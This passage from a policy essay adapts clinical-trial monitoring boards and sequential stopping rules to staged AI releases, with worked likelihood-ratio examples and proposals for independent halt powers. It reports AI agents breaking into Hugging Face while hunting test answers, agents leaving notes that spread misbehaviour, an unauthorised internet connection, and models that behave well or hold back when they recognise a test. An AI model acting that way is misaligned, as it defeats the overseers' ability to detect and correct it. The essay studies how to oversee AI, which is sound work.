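- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing;
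- releasing a model above a stated level of ability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.

A contract could create this power before any law did. It would state what evidence a stop requires and how long the stop lasts, and give the company a fast appeal process. Evaluators would also have to record their decisions not to act. The power would take effect only once an agreed number of companies had signed, so that the first company to sign would not be the only one to slow down.

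The proposal has weaknesses, several of which Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge. A company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. Supervisors may also hesitate to use their powers. The Swiss regulator, for example, voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

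The case for relying on access and publication is partly practical, because Anthropic could introduce both within weeks without waiting for a law or for its competitors. A company might also show less to evaluators who could halt its work. Amodei argues that good practices can spread from one company to others. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that the controls and audits in the White House accord should make people more confident that the technology will work as intended.

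An ethics committee or the FDA can still stop a trial if the sponsor ignores its board's warning of a serious danger. If Anthropic rejected METR's advice, METR could publish its objections and hope that customers, investors or lawmakers acted on them.

Reviews also have to be published early enough to affect the decision. METR's reviews of the August risk report took roughly two to three months, so a review at that pace would appear long after Anthropic's 14-day wait ended. Embedded staff may work faster because they can read documents as Anthropic writes them. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would be closer to the time METR's reviews took.

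## A stopping rule for a staged AI release, worked through

This section works through a rule for deciding when an AI release may move to its next stage. OpenAI did not announce such a rule for GPT-6 Astra. The example uses invented numbers and concerns a company releasing an AI agent that can edit files, send email and make payments for its users.

### What the company decides first

A session is one task from start to finish. A serious incident is any action that the user did not authorise and that destroys data, sends private information to an outsider or spends money. The company tolerates an incident in 1 of every 10,000 sessions but not in 3 of every 10,000. It sets these rates by judging how much harm users should have to bear, because they cannot be derived from statistics.

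The company's staff use the new agent for the first 2,000 sessions, invited customers for the next 8,000, and a wider group for 40,000 more. These totals count only sessions with the new agent. In each stage, a computer randomly assigns half of the tasks to the new agent and half to the version already on sale.

Three outside reviewers classify each suspected incident without knowing which version was involved, and the majority decides. A session enters the count a week after it ends, because some damage takes time to discover, as some deaths did in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.

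If the alarm sounds, the company withdraws the new agent and returns its users to the old version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar limited stage with criteria fixed in advance, and notes that restoring an old version does not undo what the new one has already done outside the company. Deleted files and completed payments need separate remedies.

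### A score that triples with each incident

The company keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each session with the new agent, it multiplies the score by the probability of that session's result at the bad rate, divided by its probability at the tolerated rate. An incident multiplies the score by 0.0003/0.0001, or 3, and a clean session multiplies it by 0.9997/0.9999, or about 0.9998. The score is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the results so far are at the bad rate than at the tolerated rate. Wald (1945) based a family of tests on this ratio in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

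The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. Two incidents can never trigger it, because they multiply the score by only 9. Three multiply it by 27, and about 1,500 clean sessions bring 27 down to 20, so three incidents trigger the alarm if they all happen within roughly the first 1,500 sessions. Each further incident extends the limit by about 5,500 sessions.

| Incidents | Alarm sounds if they happen within the first |
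|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 sessions |
| 4 | 7,000 sessions |
| 5 | 12,500 sessions |
| 6 | 18,000 sessions |
| 7 | 23,500 sessions |

### Why false alarms stay below 5%

This is an anytime-valid test, so the company can check the score after every session without raising the false-alarm rate above its limit. This works because the running score is equivalent to the money held by a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes all of it on every session. At the tolerated rate, each session multiplies the gambler's money on average by 0.0001 × 3 + 0.9999 × (0.9997/0.9999), which is exactly 1. The game is fair, so no plan for when to stop can leave the gambler with more than £1 on average.

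Suppose many gamblers play, each stopping on reaching £20. If more than 5% of them got there, those gamblers alone would bring the average above £1 (20 × 0.05), since nobody's money can fall below zero. But the average in a fair game stays at £1, so at most 5% can ever reach £20, however long they play. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If the agent is safer than the tolerated rate, the game is worse than fair for the gambler and the 5% limit still holds.

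The inequality slightly overstates the chance of a false alarm here. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that the gap comes mainly from overshoot. An incident usually carries the score well past 20 instead of exactly to it, so fewer gamblers can reach 20. With these numbers, an agent at the tolerated rate has about a 3.5% chance of ever setting off the alarm.

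The rule also needs a test for general release, because the absence of an alarm does not show that the agent is safe. The company can use the same score, with 1/20 as the threshold. A score of 1/20 means that the results are 20 times more probable at the tolerated rate than at the bad one, and by the same argument as before, an agent at the bad rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that score. At the end of the third stage, reaching it requires six or fewer incidents in 50,000 sessions. An agent at the tolerated rate has a 76% chance of meeting this requirement, and one at the bad rate has less than a 1% chance. An agent whose score is between the two limits stays in the third stage until the score reaches one of them.

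### How long a bad agent goes unnoticed

At the bad rate, the logarithm of the score rises by about 0.00013 per session on average, which is the gain from incidents, 0.0003 × ln 3, minus the loss of about 0.0002 from clean sessions. The alarm goes off when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or 3.0, and dividing 3.0 by 0.00013 gives roughly 23,000 sessions. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) applies the same formula to an AI classifier for which the logarithm rises by 0.05 per observation, and gets an alarm after about 92 observations even with a stricter limit on false alarms. The alarm takes so much longer for the agent because nearly every session is clean, and a clean session provides little evidence about the incident rate.

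Overshoot raises the average to about 26,000 sessions. By then the agent will have caused about eight serious incidents, five more than the company would tolerate. Some bad agents set off the alarm much sooner than others, as the table shows.

| By the end of | Sessions so far | Chance of an alarm at the tolerated rate | Chance of an alarm at the bad rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, staff | 2,000 | 0.05% | 1% |
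| Stage 2, invited customers | 10,000 | 0.8% | 23% |
| Stage 3, wider group | 50,000 | 3% | 88% |

The staff stage therefore has almost no chance of catching a bad agent statistically. It is still useful because staff can report near misses and the company can repair any damage more easily. But passing this stage without an alarm is not evidence that the agent is ready for customers.

The rule also often misses agents that are only moderately worse than the company will tolerate. The score rises on average only if incidents happen in more than about 1.8 of every 10,000 sessions. At 1.5 incidents per 10,000, the score tends to fall, and most agents with that rate would never set off the alarm.

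An agent at the bad rate would look like this if the company missed half of its incidents. That could easily happen, because nobody can read 50,000 sessions closely and the company would probably use another AI model to select sessions for review. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examines what happens when a supplier changes such a model without telling users. It proposes having the model regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. If its scores change, the model must have changed, because the examples have not. In Li's tests, this method detected a silent version change in 60 of 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system under evaluation.

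### What the comparison group adds

The alarm compares the agent with a fixed rate, so it cannot show that the agent caused the incidents. A fault at a payment provider, for instance, might produce unauthorised payments with either version. The company can check this in the randomised group, where each incident is equally likely to come from either version if the two are equally dangerous. If the new version is three times as dangerous, about three quarters of the incidents should come from it.

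A second score can use this. It rises by half when an incident comes from the new agent (0.75/0.5) and halves when one comes from the old agent (0.25/0.5). It reaches 20 after eight incidents in a row from the new agent. If the old agent is at the tolerated rate and the new one at the bad rate, reaching 20 typically takes about 23 incidents, or 57,000 sessions in each group. The main alarm will usually sound long before that, and the reviewers will have to judge the cause from the details of a few incidents.

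### Compared with alpha spending

An alpha-spending plan would start from a planned total, say 50,000 sessions. In the simplest plan, which spends all the alpha at the end, the company stops the release if it has counted ten or more incidents by then. This catches 93% of bad agents, compared with 88% for the running score, at about the same false-alarm rate. But the company learns nothing until the last session. Adding a few earlier looks with an O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function would give it results sooner, with little loss of power.

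Alpha spending is therefore the better choice for a release with a known end. But it leaves no alpha after session 50,000, when general release begins and the agent may stay in use for years. The running score needs no planned total, and its guarantee covers those years too. It also suits software that can check every session, whereas a trial's board meets only a few times a year.

Many companies use neither method. Li describes a common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test whenever a new result arrives. In Li's experiment, this practice gave a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. The Coronary Drug Project's statisticians had faced the same problem with clofibrate.

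### Tests of this kind on real AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply anytime-valid tests to working AI systems. *WATCH* (2025) presents a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the data reaching a deployed system and raises an alarm when the changes are harmful. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test to the scores from a verifier, a program that checks an agent's work as the agent proceeds. The test kept false alarms within the chosen limit on every dataset, while acting directly on the verifier's scores sometimes produced more false alarms than the limit allowed.

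Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use a likelihood ratio like Wald's to audit a system before release. The auditor chooses each test case based on the earlier ones and can stop at any time. One score measures the evidence that the system has a serious weakness, and another measures the evidence that the auditor's search will not find one. Zhou and colleagues compare these scores to a trial's boundaries for benefit and futility. They sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases, because they were looking for kinds of task on which the system fails often. Passing the audit shows that the system is sound only if the auditor would have found any weakness that existed.

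Using these tests to decide whether a release may go ahead goes beyond their established use. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that nobody had yet used them to judge whether the evidence behind a governance decision is sufficient.

### Disasters too rare to count

The rule cannot trigger before the third incident, so it is useless against a disaster that must not happen even once. The company would want strong evidence beforehand that the rate of such disasters is extremely low, which requires many sessions without one. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no incidents in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 30,000 sessions without an incident, and ruling out a rate above 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

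Drug companies use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Public safety tests for AI are far too small to reveal much about rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of passing all 313 requests in StrongREJECT. The largest set it reviews has 2,100 requests, and a perfect result rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 700.

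A popular AI product might reach 3 million sessions quickly, but if the disaster rate were 1 in a million, those sessions would cause three disasters on average. Engineers faced a similar problem with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

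Some methods try to learn more from fewer tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes altering a model so that a rare failure becomes common, studying those failures, and using them to estimate the rate in the original model. This gives an estimate even when 2,000 ordinary runs would typically show no failures, but the company must already know which failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Its method relies on repeated independent tests, and without further assumptions it would still need millions of them to show that this chance is below 1 in a million.

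A clean record may also mean that nobody noticed the incidents. For this reason, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calls the first phase in the life of a harm "No Evidenced Occurrence."

### Incidents that come together

Ville's inequality allows the sessions to depend on one another, as long as the chance of an incident in each session stays at or below 1 in 10,000 whatever has happened before. Cooperating agents can break this condition, as OpenAI's did when they left notes for one another that made further misbehaviour more likely.

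Suppose incidents always come in threes but the average rate is still 1 in 10,000 sessions. A single group of three within the first 1,500 sessions would set off the alarm, and the chance of a false alarm at some point would rise from 3.5% to about 26%. The reviewers could count each connected episode as one incident. That would fix the statistical problem, but an attack by hundreds of agents would count the same as one mistaken payment. The company would need a separate rule to stop the release at once after any coordinated episode.

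Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show how badly a monitor can fail when its assumptions do not hold. They attached an anytime-valid monitor to AI models that forecast series such as weather, traffic and electricity use. The monitor assumes its data are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. On artificial data with this property, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm. On the real data, all 135 runs did, where Ville's inequality would have allowed only about 7 if the data had been exchangeable.

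Some of those alarms may have been justified, since real weather and traffic change. But Han and Qu also fed the complete system artificial data with no such changes, and an alarm went off in all 60 runs. The system was continually adjusting its forecasts, and something in that process made the scores depend on one another. The automatic response to the alarms also did harm, and in one case it multiplied a sudden forecasting error by 12.

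Counting the agent's incidents is a simpler kind of test, and people, not software, would respond to its alarm. But Han and Qu's main advice still applies, which is to try the whole monitoring system on data known to be harmless before relying on its guarantee.

### Updates in the middle of a stage

Drug companies rarely change a drug during a trial, though Eli Lilly did in PROWESS. AI companies update their models often. If every version stays within the tolerated rate, the limit on false alarms still holds after an update. But an old version's good record could make a bad new version harder to detect.

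After 20,000 clean sessions, the score is about 0.018. If the company then installs an update with the bad rate, the score starts from that low value and takes about 54,000 sessions to reach the stopping threshold, instead of 23,000. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) makes the related theoretical point that Ville's inequality does not by itself justify changing a later experiment.

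The safer course is to restart the score at 1 with each update and whenever the company gives the agent wider permissions. But each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance below 5% over five versions, the company could allow each version a 1% chance and raise the alarm level to 100. It would then take at least five incidents to trigger an alarm, and a bad version would typically run for about 36,000 sessions first, not counting overshoot. A company that updates its agent every few thousand sessions would hardly ever gather enough evidence on one version.

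Engineers have tried to use evidence from one version of a program to judge the next by assuming that the program improves steadily as they fix its faults. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Under the model, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the reliability that aircraft need, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. The model also assumes that each fix helps, but an update to an AI agent may make it worse.

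### Models that recognise a test

A company can avoid exposing users to a dangerous agent by testing it in simulated sessions first. Those sessions are informative only if the agent behaves as it would in real use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to their test, which suggests that they could tell they were being tested. The test prompted bad behaviour in that case, but an agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test is a greater problem for a stopping rule.

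If an agent recognised 90% of its simulated sessions as tests and behaved perfectly in them, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean sessions would be evidence of how it behaves in real use. They would rule out incident rates above 1 in 1,000, instead of the 1 in 10,000 that the full 30,000 would suggest. The company would not know this, because it cannot observe what share of the tests the agent recognised. Adding the simulated sessions to the running score would also lower it and delay the alarm once real users arrived. The rule therefore counts only real tasks, although the agent may mistake some of these for tests in the staff stage if employees give it unusual work.

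### Warning signs and capability thresholds

A company that cannot wait for disasters can count precursors, which are less serious events that tend to come before them. For this agent, a precursor might be an attempt to exceed its permissions that the company's controls block. If there were 100 blocked attempts for every disaster, 30,000 sessions without a blocked attempt would rule out a disaster rate above 1 in a million. Counting disasters instead would require 100 times as many sessions. The company could use the same running score to count precursors.

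The calculation depends on the ratio of 100 blocked attempts to 1 disaster, which nobody can measure before any disasters have happened. Blocked attempts are a surrogate endpoint, as extra heartbeats were in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, and treating a surrogate can make it a worse predictor of the outcome. Suppose the company's training makes blocked attempts ten times rarer but leaves the disaster rate unchanged. The ratio falls to 10 to 1, and 30,000 clean sessions then rule out only disaster rates above 1 in 100,000.

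A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, can trigger a stop even earlier, before any incident or precursor has occurred, because it depends on what a model can do in tests. If a model really cannot carry out an attack, the company does not need to know how often the model would try.

But measured ability is also a surrogate, and it can overstate or understate the risk. A very capable model with good safeguards may do little harm, while a model that seems weak in tests may do more with better tools or instructions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature because what the most advanced systems can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software around them. A model might also hold back if it recognises a capability test.

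A company can guard against part of the surrogate problem by training against some kinds of precursor and using others only for monitoring. If only the kinds it trained against become rare, the training has probably suppressed the warning signs without removing their cause. If all kinds become rare, that is better evidence that the agent has become safer, though the company still would not know how many blocked attempts correspond to one disaster.

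## What the cases share and what an AI monitoring board would need

The table compares the main decisions in the trials with four that AI companies made in 2026.

| Case | What prompted the decision | Trigger set beforehand | Who saw the data | Who decided | Main dispute or open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary Drug Project, high-dose oestrogen, 1970 | More non-fatal heart attacks | No single boundary | A committee that included trial staff, then outsiders | The outside Policy Board | Whether to stop for lower-risk men |
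| Propranolol trial, 1981 | Fewer deaths | Yes | Independent board | NHLBI, on the board's advice | Whether to continue for nine more months |
| Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989 | More deaths on two drugs | Yes, as an advisory boundary | Board, trial statisticians, NHLBI | NHLBI, on the board's advice | How widely to apply the result |
| Women's Health Initiative, combined pill, 2002 | More breast cancer and overall harm | Yes | Board, trial statisticians, NHLBI | NHLBI, on the board's advice | What the result meant for younger women |
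| Women's Health Initiative, oestrogen alone, 2004 | More strokes, little prospect of benefit | Yes, but the results had not crossed it | Board, trial statisticians, NHLBI | NIH, after the board split | Whether to stop at all |
| PROWESS, 2000 | Fewer deaths | Yes | Independent board | Eli Lilly, the sponsor | Whether the benefit was real |
| Aducanumab trials, 2019 | A forecast of failure | Yes | A contractor and the board | Biogen, on the board's advice | Whether the forecast was sound |
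| LIGHT, 2015 | Orexigen published early results | No | Board, FDA, many people at Orexigen | Both companies, on the steering committee's advice | Whether the trial could have continued |
| OpenAI's training pause after the July 2026 attack | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | None published | OpenAI, later METR and Redwood | OpenAI | Why recognition took eight weeks |
| OpenAI's release of Astra, September 2026 | The model crossed the Critical threshold for hacking | Yes, in words | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI | Whether the safeguards were good enough |
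| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | An unauthorised internet connection | Only for the affected activity | OpenAI | OpenAI | What result justified the restart |
| Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests, 2026 | Claude models broke into real organisations | None known | Anthropic | Anthropic | Whether the new controls are enough |

Six of the eight trial decisions had a stopping rule in place before the results came in, but a rule did not guarantee a good decision. PROWESS followed its rule and the drug later failed, and Biogen's rule gave the wrong forecast for one of its two trials. But because Biogen's rule was on record, statisticians could work out where it had gone wrong and suggest a better one. Nobody can check OpenAI's October restart this way, because OpenAI never announced what result its break-out tests had to reach.

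In all eight trial decisions, people outside the sponsor's staff had seen the results by treatment arm before the sponsor decided. Van Norman (2021), in *Data Safety and Monitoring Boards*, considers this independent review crucial to a large trial's scientific integrity. In the AI cases, the company collected and judged the evidence and made the decision, and outsiders mostly became involved afterwards.

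Sponsors usually took their boards' advice to stop. The open conflicts, over LIGHT and AstraZeneca's vaccine, were about what the companies told the public, so an AI board would need the freedom to speak publicly as well as influence over pauses. These trials are well known because they changed practice or caused arguments, so they cannot show how often monitoring boards succeed.

### Earlier proposals

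Several researchers have proposed boards or regulators for AI. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), set out the choices a company faces, from voting rules to funding, when it creates a board to promote ethical conduct. They see such a board as an extra layer of defence and doubt that one design would suit every company. The only board they found with binding power was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

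They also describe two failures. Google closed an advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over its members. At Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to approve or forbid large training runs and certain uses of the resulting models. Before each major step, the developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. She concedes that nobody can yet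 write a complete safety case for models far more advanced than those of 2025, so she thinks pauses are likely.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts to examine what AI regulators could learn from how the FDA regulates the riskiest medical devices. It recommends that developers show a model is safe before they sell it, and that the law require them to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proves harmful. It also warns that the FDA mostly judges a device in a narrow setting, whereas people use a general AI model for many purposes.

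None of these proposals develops an AI version of a trial's monitoring board, whose members check results as they accumulate against limits agreed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms for checking powerful people and organisations, including advance registration of trials but not monitoring boards. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, discusses assessing AI models with methods inspired by trials. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) calls for staged studies with stopping rules fixed in advance, but only for medical AI.

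### Remit, members and pay

The cases and proposals suggest an AI monitoring board that would follow one company's most capable models through training, internal use and each stage of release. Reviewing only releases would miss incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by an unreleased prototype. Hastings-Woodhouse places checkpoints before and after pretraining, before staff start using the model, and before the model gets access to new systems, data or computing power. A company that sells its models would add a checkpoint before each wider group of customers gets access.

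The board could have five to seven members, at the upper end of the range for trials. Together, they would need to understand computer security, AI testing and statistics, and at least one should represent people who do not use the product but might be harmed by it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating machine learning publications as proof of expertise in the technology's dangers. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk.

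The company should not choose the members on its own, because a conflict of interest like that of the Vioxx board's chairman would undermine trust in the board. A regulator could check the company's nominees, as Ellenberg suggested for drug trials. Members would serve fixed terms, and the company could not remove them for giving unwelcome advice.

An AI board's money should come from a fund that the company cannot cut off after a disagreement, since reliance on NIH grants weakened some trial boards. Several companies could pay into a common fund, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. Meta pays years in advance into a trust that finances its Oversight Board, which had an annual budget of $20 million when Schuett and colleagues wrote. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a waiting period before anyone who has supervised a company can work for it.

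### Data and charter

The board would receive monitoring alerts, incident reports and test results at the same time as the company's managers. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the full board learned of the growing harm more than two weeks after NHLBI did. The board's own staff should also be able to search the original records. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can delay information or bury it in long documents. Even honest summaries can hide mistakes like the one that affected blood sugar readings in the University Group Diabetes Program.

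Part-time members could not follow all this themselves, so a small full-time staff would do the work that the independent statistician does in a trial. The staff would also connect warnings from different teams, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have done between May and July 2026.

Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report at regular intervals, and also whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount or a model shows an ability listed as dangerous. She would set the threshold for reporting an ability well below the threshold for pausing, so that the board learns of a danger before it has to act.

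Before each stage, the board and the company would agree on a charter. The charter could use a numerical rule, such as the running score, for common incidents. For disasters too rare to count, it would list events that stop the stage at once. While writing these rules, the board members could judge invented incidents, as the Women's Health Initiative's board did with invented results. They would then discover their disagreements before they had to decide about a real incident.

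The charter would also specify when its rules expire. Biogen kept its futility rule for aducanumab even after raising the dose. An AI company that substantially changes a model, or gives it wider permissions, should have to agree on the rules again.

Some questions will remain open when a stage ends. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for findings about one model that a company has not dealt with when it starts on the next. They suggest each company publish in advance which tests, incidents and uncertainties it must resolve before the next major step.

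### Halting and restarting

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any employee who suspects an immediate danger halt a test or training run by contacting one duty officer. The officer would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to explain the halt in writing within an hour, and the board would learn of it within several more hours if the danger seemed credible. Under this rule, a single worried engineer could have stopped OpenAI's hacking test on 27 June. The halt should also cover every copy of the model, since OpenAI at first missed one in July.

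Some employees will raise false alarms, and a few might use the power for sabotage. The halt should therefore end after about three days unless the board extends it. A short halt needs less evidence than a long one because it costs less. Suppose stopping costs $10 million a day, and the accident the company fears would do $1 billion of damage. A three-day halt costs $30 million, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 3% chance of preventing the accident. A 60-day halt costs $600 million and would need more than a 60% chance.

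Restarting would require a board vote, based on conditions the board had set before the repairs were complete. The tests should cover dangers other than the one that caused the halt, unlike the test of Astra that OpenAI modelled on the July attack.

Hastings-Woodhouse would require more than a simple majority to resume training or pass a checkpoint. Under a two-thirds rule, four members of a five-member board would have to agree, so any two could make the company wait. Schuett and colleagues warn that demanding voting rules can bias a board towards inaction. Here, inaction would keep training paused or hold the model at its checkpoint, which is the safer mistake in most cases. Under the same rule, the Coronary Drug Project committee's 7 to 5 vote to keep lower-risk men on high-dose oestrogen would have failed, and the Policy Board would not have had to overrule the committee.

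### Protecting staff and informing the public

Employees need to know they can safely talk to the board. To avoid a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals, the charter could list the few things staff may not share with the board, as Anthropic's terms with METR do.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a procedure for employee complaints like that of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, has to settle the disagreement. The employee can stay anonymous by having a representative present the case, and can appeal the decision.

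The board would announce every halt and restart within a few days and explain its reasons within about a month. OpenAI announced its October restart too late for anyone outside to question it. Some details would have to stay secret because they would help attackers. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this but would never let a company hide that it had made a decision. They also want companies to publish how long each new model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A widening gap between the two figures would suggest that checking is falling behind, although a long check can still be a poor one.

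If an AI company compares two versions of a model on randomly assigned tasks, the board should keep the running totals secret, as trial boards do with interim results. That practice would not justify secrecy about a halt, or about an attack on another company.

### How much power the board should have

| Authority | Example | What happens if the company disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Most trial monitoring boards | The company proceeds, and outsiders may never know |
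| Advice published if overridden | Sweden's Council on Legislation | The company proceeds but has to explain itself publicly |
| Binding halt | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The company has to stop unless it wins an appeal |

A monitoring board's private advice can be enough to stop a trial, even when it is very expensive to follow. Pfizer gave up torcetrapib on the day the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping. But a drug company knows that ethics committees and the regulator can act if it ignores such advice.

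An AI company has less to fear, except from the European Commission once the company releases a model in Europe. Private advice would be weakest during training and internal use, when outsiders might never learn that the board had objected. Axon's advisers had no legal backing either, and their strongest response was to resign.

Publishing overruled advice makes it harder to ignore. In Sweden, senior judges on the Council on Legislation give a public opinion on proposed laws before parliament votes. They cannot block a law, but everyone can see when the government goes ahead against their advice. Publicity also led AstraZeneca to update its vaccine figures within days.

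Publicity works only if customers, investors or lawmakers care, and it does little good after the company has acted. The company should therefore have to publish its reasons for overriding the board and then wait, perhaps for a week, before it proceeds. METR can publish criticism of Anthropic, but Anthropic has not promised to wait for it.

The power to order a binding halt is the strongest protection in principle, but AI companies disagree about whether outsiders should have it. OpenAI has proposed an outside evaluator that could not block a release, while Anthropic would let the government block or reverse one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Few companies have strong oversight even from their own directors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of twelve companies had a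 board-level risk committee.

A board's formal power can also fail when the board uses it. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within days, and new directors replaced the old board. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) concludes that even a body that can overrule the chief executive may not be enough. He would also protect the company's internal safety teams from dismissal and fund them separately. Even under a contract with an outside board, a company could refuse to stop if it were willing to pay for breaking the contract.

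The board could hold a different power for each kind of decision. Its routine suggestions could stay private. If the company wanted to start a new stage against the board's advice, it would have to publish its reasons and wait. The board could order a binding halt in emergencies, because a short stop does relatively little harm, and before steps the company could not undo. Until a law supports these powers, they would depend on a contract the company chose to sign.

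### Objections

A company that pauses may lose its lead to a less careful rival. This is a weak objection to a three-day halt, or even to OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, but a serious one to a pause of several months. A common rule would impose the delay on rivals too. Google has proposed that companies submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

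Such a rule would not bind a laboratory that operates only abroad. If a company believed that pausing while a foreign rival continued was more dangerous than proceeding, it could override the board's advice and publish its argument for others to judge. A company could not override a binding halt, so competition remains the best reason for it to reject one.

Some releases are also irreversible. A drug company can recall its pills, but once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with a copy can keep using it. A stopping rule triggered by incidents after release cannot help much then. The company should need the board's consent before publishing the weights, and it should first release the model in stages, with access only through its own servers. These measures would not cover stolen weights, which is a reason for the board to examine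 security during training.

People who never chose to use an AI system may bear much of its risk. Patients in a trial have agreed to take part, and most might benefit, but Hugging Face had not agreed to anything when OpenAI's agents attacked it. An AI board should therefore count harm to outsiders separately, so that benefits to users can't cancel it out. The Women's Health Initiative's global index allowed this kind of offsetting, since a drop in hip fractures could offset a rise in strokes. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests ways to involve affected people, including panels of the public and an ombudsman who would record complaints about AI.

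Experts are scarce for AI boards, as they are for trial boards, and serious oversight can take many people. In 2023 Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had more than 1,000 staff and its nuclear regulator about 700, while METR's team at Anthropic has six people. One outside board could serve several companies, which Schuett and colleagues expect would build expertise and save money. But a single board's blind spots would affect all of those companies, and they would worry about their secrets reaching rivals. It would be more practical to limit boards at first to the few companies with the most capable models, and to have newcomers work alongside experienced members.

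A board may also come to see problems the way the company does, which is called capture. The risk starts with the choice of members. In May 2026 the White House was reportedly planning a working group on AI oversight with members only from government and industry. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) objected that this would leave out independent researchers and civil society.

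NASA's practice for software that could endanger astronauts offers a partial remedy. A separate team, with its own managers and budget, checks the software. An AI board could have the same protections and publish its votes, including its decisions not to act, so that outsiders could notice if it never objected. It would still depend on the company for access, and many of its members would have worked for AI companies or hope to. Schuett and colleagues raise the possibility of a central organisation to oversee the boards, but that organisation would need experts from the same small group.
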